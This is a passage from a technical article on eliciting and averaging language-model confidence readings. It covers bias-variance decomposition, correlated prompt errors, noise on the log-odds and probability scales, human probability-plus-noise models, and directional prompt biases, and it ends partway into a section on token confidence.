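Squaring the right-hand side gives $(X-m)^2 + 2(X-m)(m-T) + (m-T)^2$. When we average over prompts, the middle term disappears, because $X - m$ averages zero and $m - T$ is the same for every prompt. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-T)^2\right] = (m-T)^2 + \text{Var}(X)$$

The left-hand side is the mean squared error, and $m - T$ is the bias.

Suppose the target in the running example is 0.4, the neutral mean. The six errors are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and their squares average .527. This is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The mean reading of 0.9 has a bias of 0.5, so the squared bias is .25, and the variance is .277. A researcher who picks one of the six prompts at random should expect a squared error of .527. Averaging the readings from all six removes the variance and leaves the squared bias of .25.

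The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the average squared error of the individual prompts, however biased they are. Some individual prompts can still do better than the average. Here the three neutral prompts have squared errors of .04, 0 and .04, all well below .25. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about averaging several forecasts from one model, and adds that the proof covers averages of probabilities but not averages of log-odds scored as probabilities.

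### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

Often the researcher compares a probability $p$ with an outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The mean squared difference is the Brier score. If the event has a chance $q$ of happening, and the outcome does not depend on which prompt the researcher used, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-Y)^2\right] = (\bar p - q)^2 + \text{Var}(p) + q(1-q)$$

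where $\bar p$ is the mean probability. The new term is the variance of the outcome itself, which no forecaster can remove.

Suppose the running example concerns an event with a chance of .60. The six probabilities average .70, slightly less than the .71 we get by averaging in log-odds, and their variance is .011. The Brier score is .010 + .011 + .240 = .261, so averaging the probabilities over prompts would lower it by only about 4%. For a settled question, such as who directed *Fight Club*, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the last term is zero.

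Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, collected five forecasts from gpt-oss-120b on each of 965 questions about news events, using the same prompt each time. The Brier score was .186 for single forecasts and .179 for the median of the five. Calibration error fell only slightly, from .110 to .107. Taking the median removed some of the noise between repeated forecasts but almost none of the miscalibration.

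Training did much more. Turtel and colleagues trained the model on past events, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome, and the calibration error of its single forecasts fell to .043. According to a statistical model, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower bias, which reduced the score by 6.1% of its original value, compared with 2.6% from lower noise and 1.3% from better use of relevant information.

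Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the Brier score falls sharply as the number of forecasts averaged rises from one to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen.

### Choosing the target

The variance depends only on the readings, but the bias changes with the target. Suppose a condition affects 10% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. The researcher asks a model how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the condition. By Bayes' theorem, the exact posterior (the probability given the test result) is

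$$\frac{.10 \times .90}{.10 \times .90 + .90 \times .10} = .50$$

Now suppose that the model's readings average .70 over the prompt population, and that this particular person does have the condition.

| Target | Value | Bias of the average reading | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −.30 | Examine the person |
| Exact posterior | .50 | +.20 | Apply Bayes' theorem |
| The model's own credence | perhaps .70 | perhaps 0 | No outside check |

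The model may have given too little weight to how rare the condition is, and so have a credence of .70. Its credence is then .20 too high, but the readings match it perfectly. Or its credence may be .50, with the prompts raising every reading. When the target is the credence, the bias is the offset shared by all the readings. A researcher who knows only the readings and the posterior cannot tell these two cases apart.

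Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used questions with these figures, among others, so that each answer had a known posterior. *OptimismBench* (2026) supports the earlier worry about using questions with a stated probability, such as the bag of balls, as a standard. All 16 models tested reported the base rate without bias when the scenario stated it, but all were biased when they had to infer a probability, fourteen towards optimism and two towards pessimism.

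The choice of target also affects how random a model's errors look. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of several language models into bias and variance, with the correct answer as the target. They stress that bias has no meaning without a target. On multiple-choice questions, they asked the most capable models for the probability that each option was correct, so these results concern confidence as well as accuracy. They found that variance accounts for a larger share of the error the longer the models reason. In the running example, variance accounts for .277/.527, or .53, of the error in the six readings if the target is 0.4, and all of it if the target is 0.9.

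### Averaging prompts with correlated errors

So far we have treated the prompts as independent draws from the population. Suppose instead that each reading has variance $v$ and that the errors of any two readings have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the sum of $n$ readings contains $n$ variances of $v$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rv$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

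$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Errors become correlated when prompts come in batches. Suppose half of all researchers write only neutral prompts, like the first three in the running example, and the other half write only leading prompts, like the last three. Across all researchers, a single reading has a variance of .277, of which .25 comes from differences between researchers. The correlation between readings from two prompts by the same researcher is .25/.277, or .90. Each researcher sees a variance of only .027 among their own prompts and would conclude that a few prompts are enough.

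Most writers vary their prompts more than that, so the table uses $r = .4$, with the same variance of .277 and squared bias of .25.

| Number of prompts | Variance of the average, $r = 0$ | Variance of the average, $r = .4$ | Mean squared error, $r = .4$ | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .277 | .277 | .527 | 1 |
| 5 | .055 | .144 | .394 | 1.9 |
| 20 | .014 | .119 | .369 | 2.3 |
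| 100 | .003 | .112 | .362 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 0 | .111 | .361 | 2.5 |

With $r = .4$, the variance cannot fall below $.4v$, which is what averaging 2.5 independent prompts would give. Asking twenty people for one prompt each could reduce the variance further than asking one person for twenty, but the bias of .25 would remain either way.

Hägele and colleagues observed the favourable case, in which the errors around the mean are independent. They collected 320 answers from the model o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias did not change.

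Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little this can help when the bias differs from question to question. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or calculate. Across questions, two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at .906. Using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that thirty answers were worth

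$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times .906} \approx 1.1$$

independent ones. In practice, averaging thirty answers reduced a typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

This result does not conflict with the one from Hägele and colleagues. In the Fermi study, the model's answers to any single question scattered independently around its average for that question. That average was often far from the truth, so when one answer was too high, the others usually were too. This shared error is a bias when we look at one question and a correlation between errors when we look across all of them. Averaging the answers does not remove it.

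Over three rounds in which models saw one another's answers and could revise their own, disagreement within each group fell by 93%, but the members' shared error did not change. The models gave Fermi estimates rather than confidence readings, and the thirty answers came from one prompt, so we cannot infer $r$ for rewordings of a confidence question from these figures.

A researcher also cannot get $r$ from the correlation between two prompts' readings, because readings rise and fall together when the credence itself differs between propositions. Xia and colleagues report that verbalized confidence is more stable across different requests in larger models. They take this as evidence that larger models can respond to many kinds of confidence prompt, but the stability could also arise because the prompts' errors are more alike in those models. Fortuna and Bertalanič could measure the correlation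 of errors because they knew the right answers.

### The wording that a benchmark happens to use

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, usually give each question in a single wording, and the same few people write all of them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluations measure, add a term for wording to the equation of classical test theory:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

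Here $\phi_i$ is the observed score on question $i$, $\theta_i$ is the model's capability on that question, $s(x_i)$ is a systematic shift caused by the wording $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. To recover $\theta_i$ by averaging, Jo and Wilson have to assume that $s$ averages zero over all natural wordings of the question. They prove that if the researcher's rewordings have an average shift of $\delta_i$ instead, the average score approaches $\theta_i + \delta_i$.

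They also state that $\delta_i$ shrinks as the researcher's rewordings become more like the natural ones, but this is not always true. Suppose people use neutral and leading prompts equally often and the correct value is the overall mean of 0.9. A list with 60% neutral prompts closely resembles natural use but averages 0.8, while a list of prompts that nobody would write could average 0.9 by luck. Resemblance limits how large the bias can get, but a closer match can still have a larger bias.

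Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with twenty rewordings of each question. Accuracy on the original wordings differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. On a task about rhyming words, one Llama model did worse with the original wording, while a Qwen and a Gemma model did better. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the differences on a film recommendation task were mostly between 0 and 8 points.

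These differences are in accuracy, not confidence, but they show that an offset from wording can persist across a whole benchmark, so adding more questions would not average it out. Since the direction of the offset varies between models, a researcher also cannot measure it on one model and subtract it from another's score.

### Confidence intervals that ignore the prompt

A persistent offset makes a large study look more certain than it is. Suppose a researcher wants a model's average log-odds over a large class of propositions and uses one prompt throughout. Readings from any one prompt have a variance of 5.0 across propositions, and the averages for different prompts vary around the population mean with a variance of .25. With $N$ propositions, the variance of the estimate is

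$$\frac{5.0}{N} + .25$$

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval includes only the first term. With 100 propositions, the interval extends .44 either side of the estimate, and if the errors are normally distributed, it contains the population mean about 58% of the time. With 10,000 propositions, it extends only .044 either side and contains the mean about 7% of the time, because the extra data narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the mean.

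*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in simulations and measured the missing variance in real evaluations. When language models rated the ideology of texts, nominal 95% intervals from the usual method covered the right value 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources of variance. In a safety classification task, the figures were 80% and 93%. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the usual standard error was 57% too small. Its intervals for each model's own average still had 93% coverage because wording had little effect on two of the three models.

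Prompts were not always the main source of variance. In the safety task, their wording explained less than 5% of the variance, while disagreement between judge models about particular answers explained 44%. Messing considers the estimate for prompts a lower bound because a language model wrote the variants, which may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers.

Even an interval that includes the prompt variance is for the average over prompts, not for the credence. Messing notes that when judges share a systematic bias, "averaging reduces variance but leaves bias intact", and the same is true of prompts that share a bias.

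### Five estimates from one reply

A cheaper way to get several readings is to ask for them all at once. In an example from Jhang, a model reads about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and judges how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it answers 2%. In a separate call that asks for five estimates with weights, it gives these:

| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
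|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | .15 | .30 | .30 | .15 | .10 |

The weighted average is 1.925%. The model writes the five numbers in order, and each new number depends on the ones already in the reply, so they are not independent readings. Dividing the variance of the list by five would therefore give a poor estimate of how much the average would vary across calls, and a worse one of how much it would vary across prompts.

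The wording of the request can also introduce bias. In a preregistered experiment, Jhang compared replies that gave several estimates with replies that also gave a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on questions with an exact posterior and by 2.05 points on questions that described the same quantity in positive or negative terms. It also widened the gap between those two descriptions by 3.88 points. Within a given set of replies, using the weights instead of a plain average changed these figures by less than 0.07 points. The request for weights therefore did its damage by changing the estimates themselves, and averaging them differently would not have repaired it.

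### Biases that survive rewording

Differently worded requests for confidence can share a bias. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models with three to eight billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each. After each answer, they told the model to state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. Average confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. They then repeated the test, this time asking for a percentage with the question "How confident are you in your answer?" Every model was still overconfident, and for four of the five the gap changed by less than 10 points. Averaging the confidence scores from the two requests would therefore have moved the gap for those four models by less than 5 points.

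The bias of an average is the average of the biases, so averaging reduces bias only when some of the biases have opposite signs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models forecasting real events all gave probabilities that were too high, by .071, .118 and .140 on average. An equal-weight average of the three would have a bias of .110, which is larger than the least biased model's .071.

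Other models and requests do produce biases of opposite signs. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. When they showed DeepSeek its own answers and asked for the probability that each was right, its stated probabilities averaged .776, although 91% of the answers were correct. Rewording that request, or asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from 1, changed the two models' confidence by .04 to .08 on average.

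Meyer and colleagues also looked at agreement between repeated answers and found that some errors were shared across runs. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight recurred in all three further runs, so an agreement measure would give them a confidence of 1. Averaging agreement with verbalized confidence did not reliably improve results for either model, though with so few wrong answers the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

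Averaging reduces only the variance, so *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing the bias from human forecasts before combining them. Researchers who care about accuracy can do this by fitting a correction to questions with known answers, although the correction may not work for every new question. In the Fermi study, such a correction removed the models' overall bias but not their errors on particular questions.

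The first step is much harder when the target is the credence. The models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on MMLU-Pro stated a confidence 25 to 60 points higher than their token confidence on the same questions. If token confidence tracks the credence, the stated figures are far too high, but if the stated figures are sincere, the token figures are far too low. We can use the known answers to check that token confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, but not to determine which of the two was closer to the credence.

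## How zero-mean noise can produce one-sided errors in probabilities

Averaging the six readings in the running example as probabilities gives .70, while averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives .71. The two averages differ because noise that averages zero on one scale may not average zero on the other.

Suppose a model's credence in a claim is 2 in log-odds, or .881, and each reading is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The errors average zero in log-odds. As probabilities, the readings are .953 and .731, so the errors are +.072 and −.150. The mean reading is .842, which is too low even though no prompt has pushed the model towards "no". Taking more readings would not remove this error, because their average would approach .842 rather than .881.

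### A scale with two ends

A step of 1 in log-odds covers less probability near 0 or 1, so an error towards 0.5 changes the probability more than an equal error towards the nearer end. The table gives the mean probability for noise of ±1 and ±2.

| Credence (log-odds) | Credence (probability) | Mean reading, noise ±1 | Mean reading, noise ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .500 | .500 |
| 1 | .731 | .690 | .611 |
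| 2 | .881 | .842 | .741 |
| 4 | .982 | .973 | .939 |

Below .50 the same thing happens in reverse, so a credence of .119 has a mean reading of .158 when the noise is plus or minus 1. If the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$ in log-odds and is not too large, the average error in probability is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

For a credence of .881 and a variance of 1, this gives −.040, close to the exact −.039.

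Errors that average zero in probability can also fail to average zero in log-odds. If the credence is .90 and the readings are .82 and .98, the errors average zero in probability. In log-odds the readings are 1.52 and 3.89, and their mean of 2.70 converts to .94, which is too high. The assumption that errors average zero is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies the scale. Using the median avoids this choice, because converting the readings does not change their order. For log-odds readings of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2 in log-odds and .881 in probability, which are the same credence.

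### Which average a scoring rule favours

Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error or by its logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Each rule has an average that suits it. For the readings .731 and .953, the table shows how much each kind of average lowers the loss, compared with the mean loss of the two readings scored separately.

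| Scoring rule | What we average | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Probabilities | .012 | .012 |
| Squared error | Log-odds | .023 | −.055 |
| Logarithmic loss | Probabilities | .009 | .337 |
| Logarithmic loss | Log-odds | .054 | .054 |

Averaging probabilities lowers the squared error by the same amount whatever happens, and averaging log-odds does the same for logarithmic loss. For squared error, this follows from the bias-variance decomposition, since the gain is the variance of the probabilities. For logarithmic loss, write the outcome as $Y$, which is 1 or 0, and the log-odds of the forecast as $\ell$:

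$$\text{log loss} = \ln(1+e^{\ell}) - Y\ell$$

The outcome multiplies $\ell$, so replacing several log-odds with their mean does not change the average of that term, and the gain comes entirely from the first term. Bias and variance therefore separate cleanly on a different scale for each scoring rule.

Under both rules, the better average to use as a forecast depends on why the readings differ. If the event's chance is .881 and the readings scatter around it, the best forecast is .881. If the chance is either .731 or .953 and the forecaster cannot tell which, the best forecast is .842.

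### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Psychologists reached conflicting conclusions about people's probability judgments. Some gave people evidence for which the correct probability was known, grouped their judgments by that probability, and found them too cautious. Others grouped judgments by stated confidence, counted how often people were right, and found them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which a stated probability is a true judgment disturbed by random error.

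In an invented example, a set of claims has true judgments of −3, −1, 1 and 3 in log-odds. Each value is equally common, and the judgments are perfectly calibrated. Each reading is 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. Here are the results for probabilities above .50.

| We group the claims by | Group | What we find | It looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| True judgment | .73 | Mean reading of .61 | Underconfidence |
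| True judgment | .95 | Mean reading of .86 | Underconfidence |
| Reading | .73 | 61% of the claims are true | Overconfidence |
| Reading | .95 | 73% of the claims are true | Overconfidence |
| Reading | .99 | 95% of the claims are true | Overconfidence |

A reading of .95 can only come from a claim with a true judgment of .73 and an upward error. High readings contain more upward errors than downward ones, so grouping claims by reading also selects for upward errors. Someone who ran only a calibration test on these readings would conclude that the model is overconfident, although its judgments are calibrated and its errors are symmetric.

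Averaging repeated readings can make a model that looked overconfident look underconfident. If a researcher takes many readings of each claim and averages the probabilities, the claims with a true judgment of .95 each average about .86. Since 95% of these claims are true, the averages are too low. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover .95.

Random error does not explain all human overconfidence. Budescu and colleagues (1997) developed a way to compare observed overconfidence with the amount that calibrated judgments plus random error would produce. In a new study, they found clearly more overconfidence than that amount. Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence as an artefact of randomness use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

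### Probability theory plus noise

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) used random error to explain several other biases in human judgment. In their model, a person judges how likely rain is by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Each remembered day carries a mark, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and the person misreads each mark with a small probability $d$. If the correct proportion is $p$, the expected estimate is

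$$(1-d)\,p + d\,(1-p) = (1-2d)\,p + d$$

Suppose it rained on 90 of 100 remembered days, and the chance $d$ of misreading any day, rainy or dry, is .1. On average, the person reads 81 of the 90 rainy days correctly and mistakes one of the ten dry days for a rainy one, so the average estimate is .82. This is below .90 because there are nine times as many rainy days as dry days to misread.

The average error is $d(1-2p)$, which is −.08 at .90, zero at .50 and +.08 at .10. Its size keeps growing as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, where it reaches .10. With symmetric noise in log-odds, the effect on the mean probability instead shrinks again near the ends of the scale. A researcher could use this difference to tell the two kinds of noise apart, given enough propositions with $p$ near 0 or 1.

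Costello and Watts proposed that people follow probability theory apart from this noise, contrary to the view that they rely on rules of thumb. Their model accounts for people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities and for the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than "A" alone. The expected estimate for "A and B" is never higher than the one for "A", but when the two are close, noise often reverses their order.

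### A prior in place of the noise

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derived the same average estimates without any misreading. Their example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Someone who remembers one throw, a success, could estimate the chance of success as 1/1, but that would be rash. A sensible person starts with a prior, an expectation formed before seeing any evidence, and adjusts it. With a symmetric prior of strength $\beta$, a person who recalls or imagines $N$ cases with $S$ successes should estimate

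$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3. Since $S$ averages $Np$, the expected estimate is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,p + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This is the Costello and Watts formula with $d = \beta/(N+2\beta)$. With $N = 8$ cases and $\beta = 1$, $d$ is .1, and a $p$ of .90 again gives an average estimate of .82.

In the first model the shortfall of .08 is a fault of memory, whereas in the second it is a reasonable allowance for having few examples, which makes individual estimates more accurate but somewhat inconsistent with each other. The two models differ in their predictions for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater tested these predictions with 59 students and two pairs of closely related weather words, "icy" with "frosty" and "normal" with "typical". Under the noise model, eight combinations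 of the answers should average zero. Seven did not, and they deviated in the directions that the prior model predicts. The prior model best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and in a second experiment with loosely related words it best fitted 52 of 84 people. When the comparison used the full spread of each person's answers, however, the prior model was ahead only on the assumption that people draw few samples.

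Both models contain a consistent underlying probability, as the true-score-plus-error equation requires, but the average reading differs from it. To recover the probability from the average, a researcher would have to know $d$ and reverse the formula, as in (.82 − .10)/.80 = .90.

### Testing for symmetric noise

The formula leads to tests that do not require knowing the correct probabilities. Add the expected estimates for A and for not-A:

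$$[(1-2d)p + d] + [(1-2d)(1-p) + d] = (1-2d) + 2d = 1$$

The two estimates still sum to 1 on average, however strong the noise, because one is too low by as much as the other is too high. Symmetric noise in log-odds gives the same result. For example, with noise of plus or minus 1, log-odds of 2 and −2 give mean probabilities of .842 and .158.

Other tests combine two events. The table gives one set of probabilities and the expected estimates when $d$ is .1.

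| Event | Probability | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .50 |
| B | .40 | .42 |
| A and B | .20 | .26 |
| A or B | .70 | .66 |
| B and not A | .20 | .26 |
| A and not B | .30 | .34 |

By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero. The estimates give .50 + .42 − .26 − .66, which is also zero, although three of the four are wrong. Each estimate contains one $d$, and the $d$'s cancel because two estimates are added and two are subtracted.

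The errors do not cancel when the numbers of added and subtracted terms differ. P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should also be zero, but the estimates give .50 + .26 − .66 = .10, which is $d$. P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) has three added terms and one subtracted, and the estimates give .20, or $2d$. The values $d$ and $2d$ are exact only under the formula above. The earlier four-term test is also only approximate if the noise is in log-odds. With noise of plus or minus 1, the result for these events would differ from zero by about .01.

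If a bias towards "yes" adds $b$ to every estimate, the estimates for A and not-A sum to $1+2b$. The first test therefore fails, and reversed questions can be used to estimate the bias. The tests with two events are much worse at revealing it. In P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the bias cancels, as $d$ does. It adds $b$ to the expression with one extra term, so a result of .10 could come from noise with a $d$ of .1, a bias of .10, or some of each.

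Costello and Watts tested the predictions by asking people about Irish weather, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 83 people judged events such as "cloudy", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". They committed the conjunction fallacy 49% of the time, yet the four-term expression averaged 0.66 points, close to the predicted zero. In a second experiment with 66 people, it averaged −3.90 and another balanced expression averaged +3.82. Each is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the answers as independent, so their pooled average of −0.01 is weaker support for the model than it looks. A later version of the model allows more noise for "and" and "or" questions, which could explain these misses. The unbalanced expressions matched the predictions better. Those with one extra term all had similar averages, and those with two averaged about twice as much.

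Passing these tests does not prove that noise is the cause, because the prior model makes the same predictions. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* also notes that several of the patterns appear if people estimate "A and B" by taking a weighted average of their estimates for A and for B.

### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were the first to look for these patterns in language models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and twelve concerned politics and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the EU. For each pair, they asked separately about A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A", and told the model to reply only with a number between 0 and 1. They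 used temperatures of 0 and 1, sending each prompt five times at temperature 1.

Eight expressions combine the answers, and each should equal zero. Two have equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, four have one extra added term, and two have two extra added terms. In all four models, how far the results were from zero depended on the number of extra terms, as it does in people. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but no model was fully consistent.

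Answers to the same prompt also varied most when their average was near .50 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths saw this as another human-like pattern. They thought the prior model was the more natural explanation, because we can describe predicting the next word as a form of Bayesian inference. They present this link between prediction and inference as a conjecture, and it depends on an assumption that may not strictly hold for tokens. Symmetric noise in log-odds would also produce this pattern of variation, because a shift of 1 in log-odds moves a probability of .50 much further than one of .95.

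Two simpler explanations for the results need to be ruled out. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model that answered .50 to every question would produce the same pattern, with misses of 0, .50 and 1.00. This corresponds to a $d$ of .5, at which an estimate contains no information about the event. Real models vary their answers, so this cannot fully explain the results, but a tendency to answer near .50 could contribute. The other explanation is a bias towards "yes". The experiment did not include a direct question about not-A, and the algebra shows that the expressions with extra terms cannot distinguish this bias from noise.

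### Later evidence on A and not-A

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b 1,728 questions about the probabilities of dice events, along with the complement of each. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of .13, counting differences in either direction as positive. This does not show that the sums were biased in one direction. If one pair sums to 1.13 and another to .87, the average difference is .13 but the average sum is exactly 1. Dividing each probability by its pair's sum made the answers almost perfectly consistent, but did not reduce their squared error against the true probabilities.

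The signed average shows whether errors tend in one direction. Li, He and Li (2026) reported it in *Beyond Calibration* for 480 pairs of questions, where one question asked whether a label was the right one for a text and the other asked whether it was not. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off and Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe.

| Model and method | Average sum for "is" and "is not" |
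|---|---|
| Qwen, token confidence | .736 |
| Qwen, verbalized confidence | 1.054 |
| Jev | 1.054 |

Symmetric noise predicts 1.000 in every row. With token confidence, Qwen gave both a statement and its negation a probability below .50 in 196 of the 480 pairs, a strong lean towards "no". With verbalized confidence, the same model leaned slightly towards "yes". Repeat noise, about .006 for Qwen's token confidence and .013 for Jev, was far too small to explain these results.

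Jev's figures also show how much the test depends on wording. Each text had three possible labels, so Li and colleagues could describe the opposite of one label as either "not X" or "Y or Z". The probabilities summed to 1.054 with "not X", but to 1.004 with "Y or Z", as symmetric noise would predict. Under the noise formula, separate estimates for three exclusive labels should also sum to $1+d$, and the estimate for "Y or Z" should be $d$ lower than the sum of the estimates for Y and Z. Jev's averages were 1.141 and .137, so a $d$ of about .14 fits both. Jev's error therefore looks mostly like a pull towards the middle when the wording is "Y or Z", but partly like a lean towards "yes" when it is "not X". Averaging Jev's two runs barely changed its inconsistency, which fits either explanation.

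More capable models seem to be more consistent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly 1. *OptimismBench* tested five models and found that they committed the conjunction fallacy on 0% to 10% of items, and three of them never did in English. People in the weather experiments committed it nearly half the time. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used a harder consistency test on seven models from 2026 and found small biases, which ran in opposite directions in different models.

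### Telling a pull from a push

Suppose a researcher knows that a model's credence in some claim is .10, but the readings average .18. Symmetric noise with a $d$ of .1 would produce this one-sided error without any push from the prompt. A leading prompt that doubled the odds of every claim, adding 0.69 in log-odds, would also turn .10 into .18, so the average alone doesn't establish that the prompt is to blame.

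The two explanations predict opposite errors for a claim on the other side of .50. If the credence is .90, the leading prompt raises the reading to .95, while the noise lowers it to .82. A researcher who tests only unlikely claims, or only likely ones, therefore cannot treat a one-sided error in the probabilities as evidence of directional prompt bias.

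## Which assumptions directional prompt biases break

A directional prompt bias occurs when a feature of the prompt, such as a leading phrase, shifts the model's confidence in a predictable direction. The harm depends on whether it shifts every proposition equally. If the leading prompts in the running example add 1.0 to the log-odds of every proposition, the levels are wrong but the propositions keep their order. If they add 1.5 to some propositions and 0.5 to others, the order can also change.

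The table shows how each kind of shift affects five assumptions behind averaging, with all readings in log-odds.

| Assumption | Same shift for every proposition | Shift that varies between propositions | Data that would show a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors average zero around the credence | Fails | Fails | Readings of a known credence |
| Errors are unrelated to the credence | Holds | Fails if the shift depends on the credence | A slope in a plot of shifts against neutral readings |
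| Errors of different prompts are independent | Holds across propositions | Fails for prompts that share the feature | Higher correlations between prompts that share the feature |
| The average does not depend on the prompt mix | Fails | Fails, and the ranking may change too | Different averages under different weights |
| Prompts preserve the order of propositions | Holds | Can fail | Changes of rank too large for repeat noise |

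### Checking each assumption

Adding an equal number of prompts that lean the other way restores a zero average only if the opposing biases are equally strong on average. For example, if "It is well known that …, isn't it?" adds 1.0 and "Surely nobody believes that …?" subtracts only 0.6, a shared offset of +0.2 remains.

The second assumption fails if a prompt shifts the model's confidence more on claims it is unsure about. Lukassen and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in their typed decision models. For most kinds of alteration, 30% of verdicts with a probability below .60 changed, against 3% of those above .90. But a constant shift can produce the same pattern. Subtracting 0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of .55 to .43, which reverses the verdict, but lowers .95 only to .92. The researcher therefore has to measure the shifts in log-odds rather than count changed verdicts.

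Researchers can plot each proposition's shift against its neutral reading to see whether the two are related, but noise alone can create a slope. If a neutral reading happens to be 0.3 too high, the shift from it to the leading reading will be 0.3 too low. High neutral readings then go with small shifts even if the true shift is constant. To avoid this, researchers can use one set of neutral readings for the horizontal axis and a separate set to calculate the shifts.

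A leading phrase breaks the independence assumption when its effect varies across propositions. Suppose credences have a variance of 2.0 across propositions and each prompt adds unrelated error with a variance of 1.0. Any two prompts then correlate at 2.0/3.0, or .67. A leading phrase that adds 1.0 to every proposition does not change this correlation. Now suppose the phrase adds nothing to a third of the propositions, 1.0 to another third and 2.0 to the rest, regardless of the credence. All leading prompts share these shifts, which have a variance of .67. Two leading prompts now correlate at 2.67/3.67 = .73, and a leading prompt correlates with a neutral one at $2.0/\sqrt{3.0 \times 3.67}$ = .60. As in the earlier example of flattering claims, the shared bias makes the leading prompts look more reliable, and averaging over more of them would not remove it.

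The prompt mix affects the level under either kind of shift, as when the "true credence" in the running example went from .60 to .80. A varying shift can also make the ranking depend on the mix. Suppose proposition P scores 0.4 on neutral prompts and Q scores 0.8, and leading prompts add 1.5 to P and 0.5 to Q. If a share $s$ of the prompt population is leading, the averages are $0.4 + 1.5s$ for P and $0.8 + 0.5s$ for Q, so Q ranks higher when $s$ is below .4 and P ranks higher when $s$ is above .4.

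The order is the easiest assumption to check, because a researcher can compare two rankings without knowing any credence.

### The same answers after different prompts

The order did change when Kim and Kang calculated the token confidence of fixed answers after different prompts. They tested five open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on four question sets, for a total of 20 combinations.

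They measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of .50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations. In every row after the first, the word "Guess:" comes directly before the answer.

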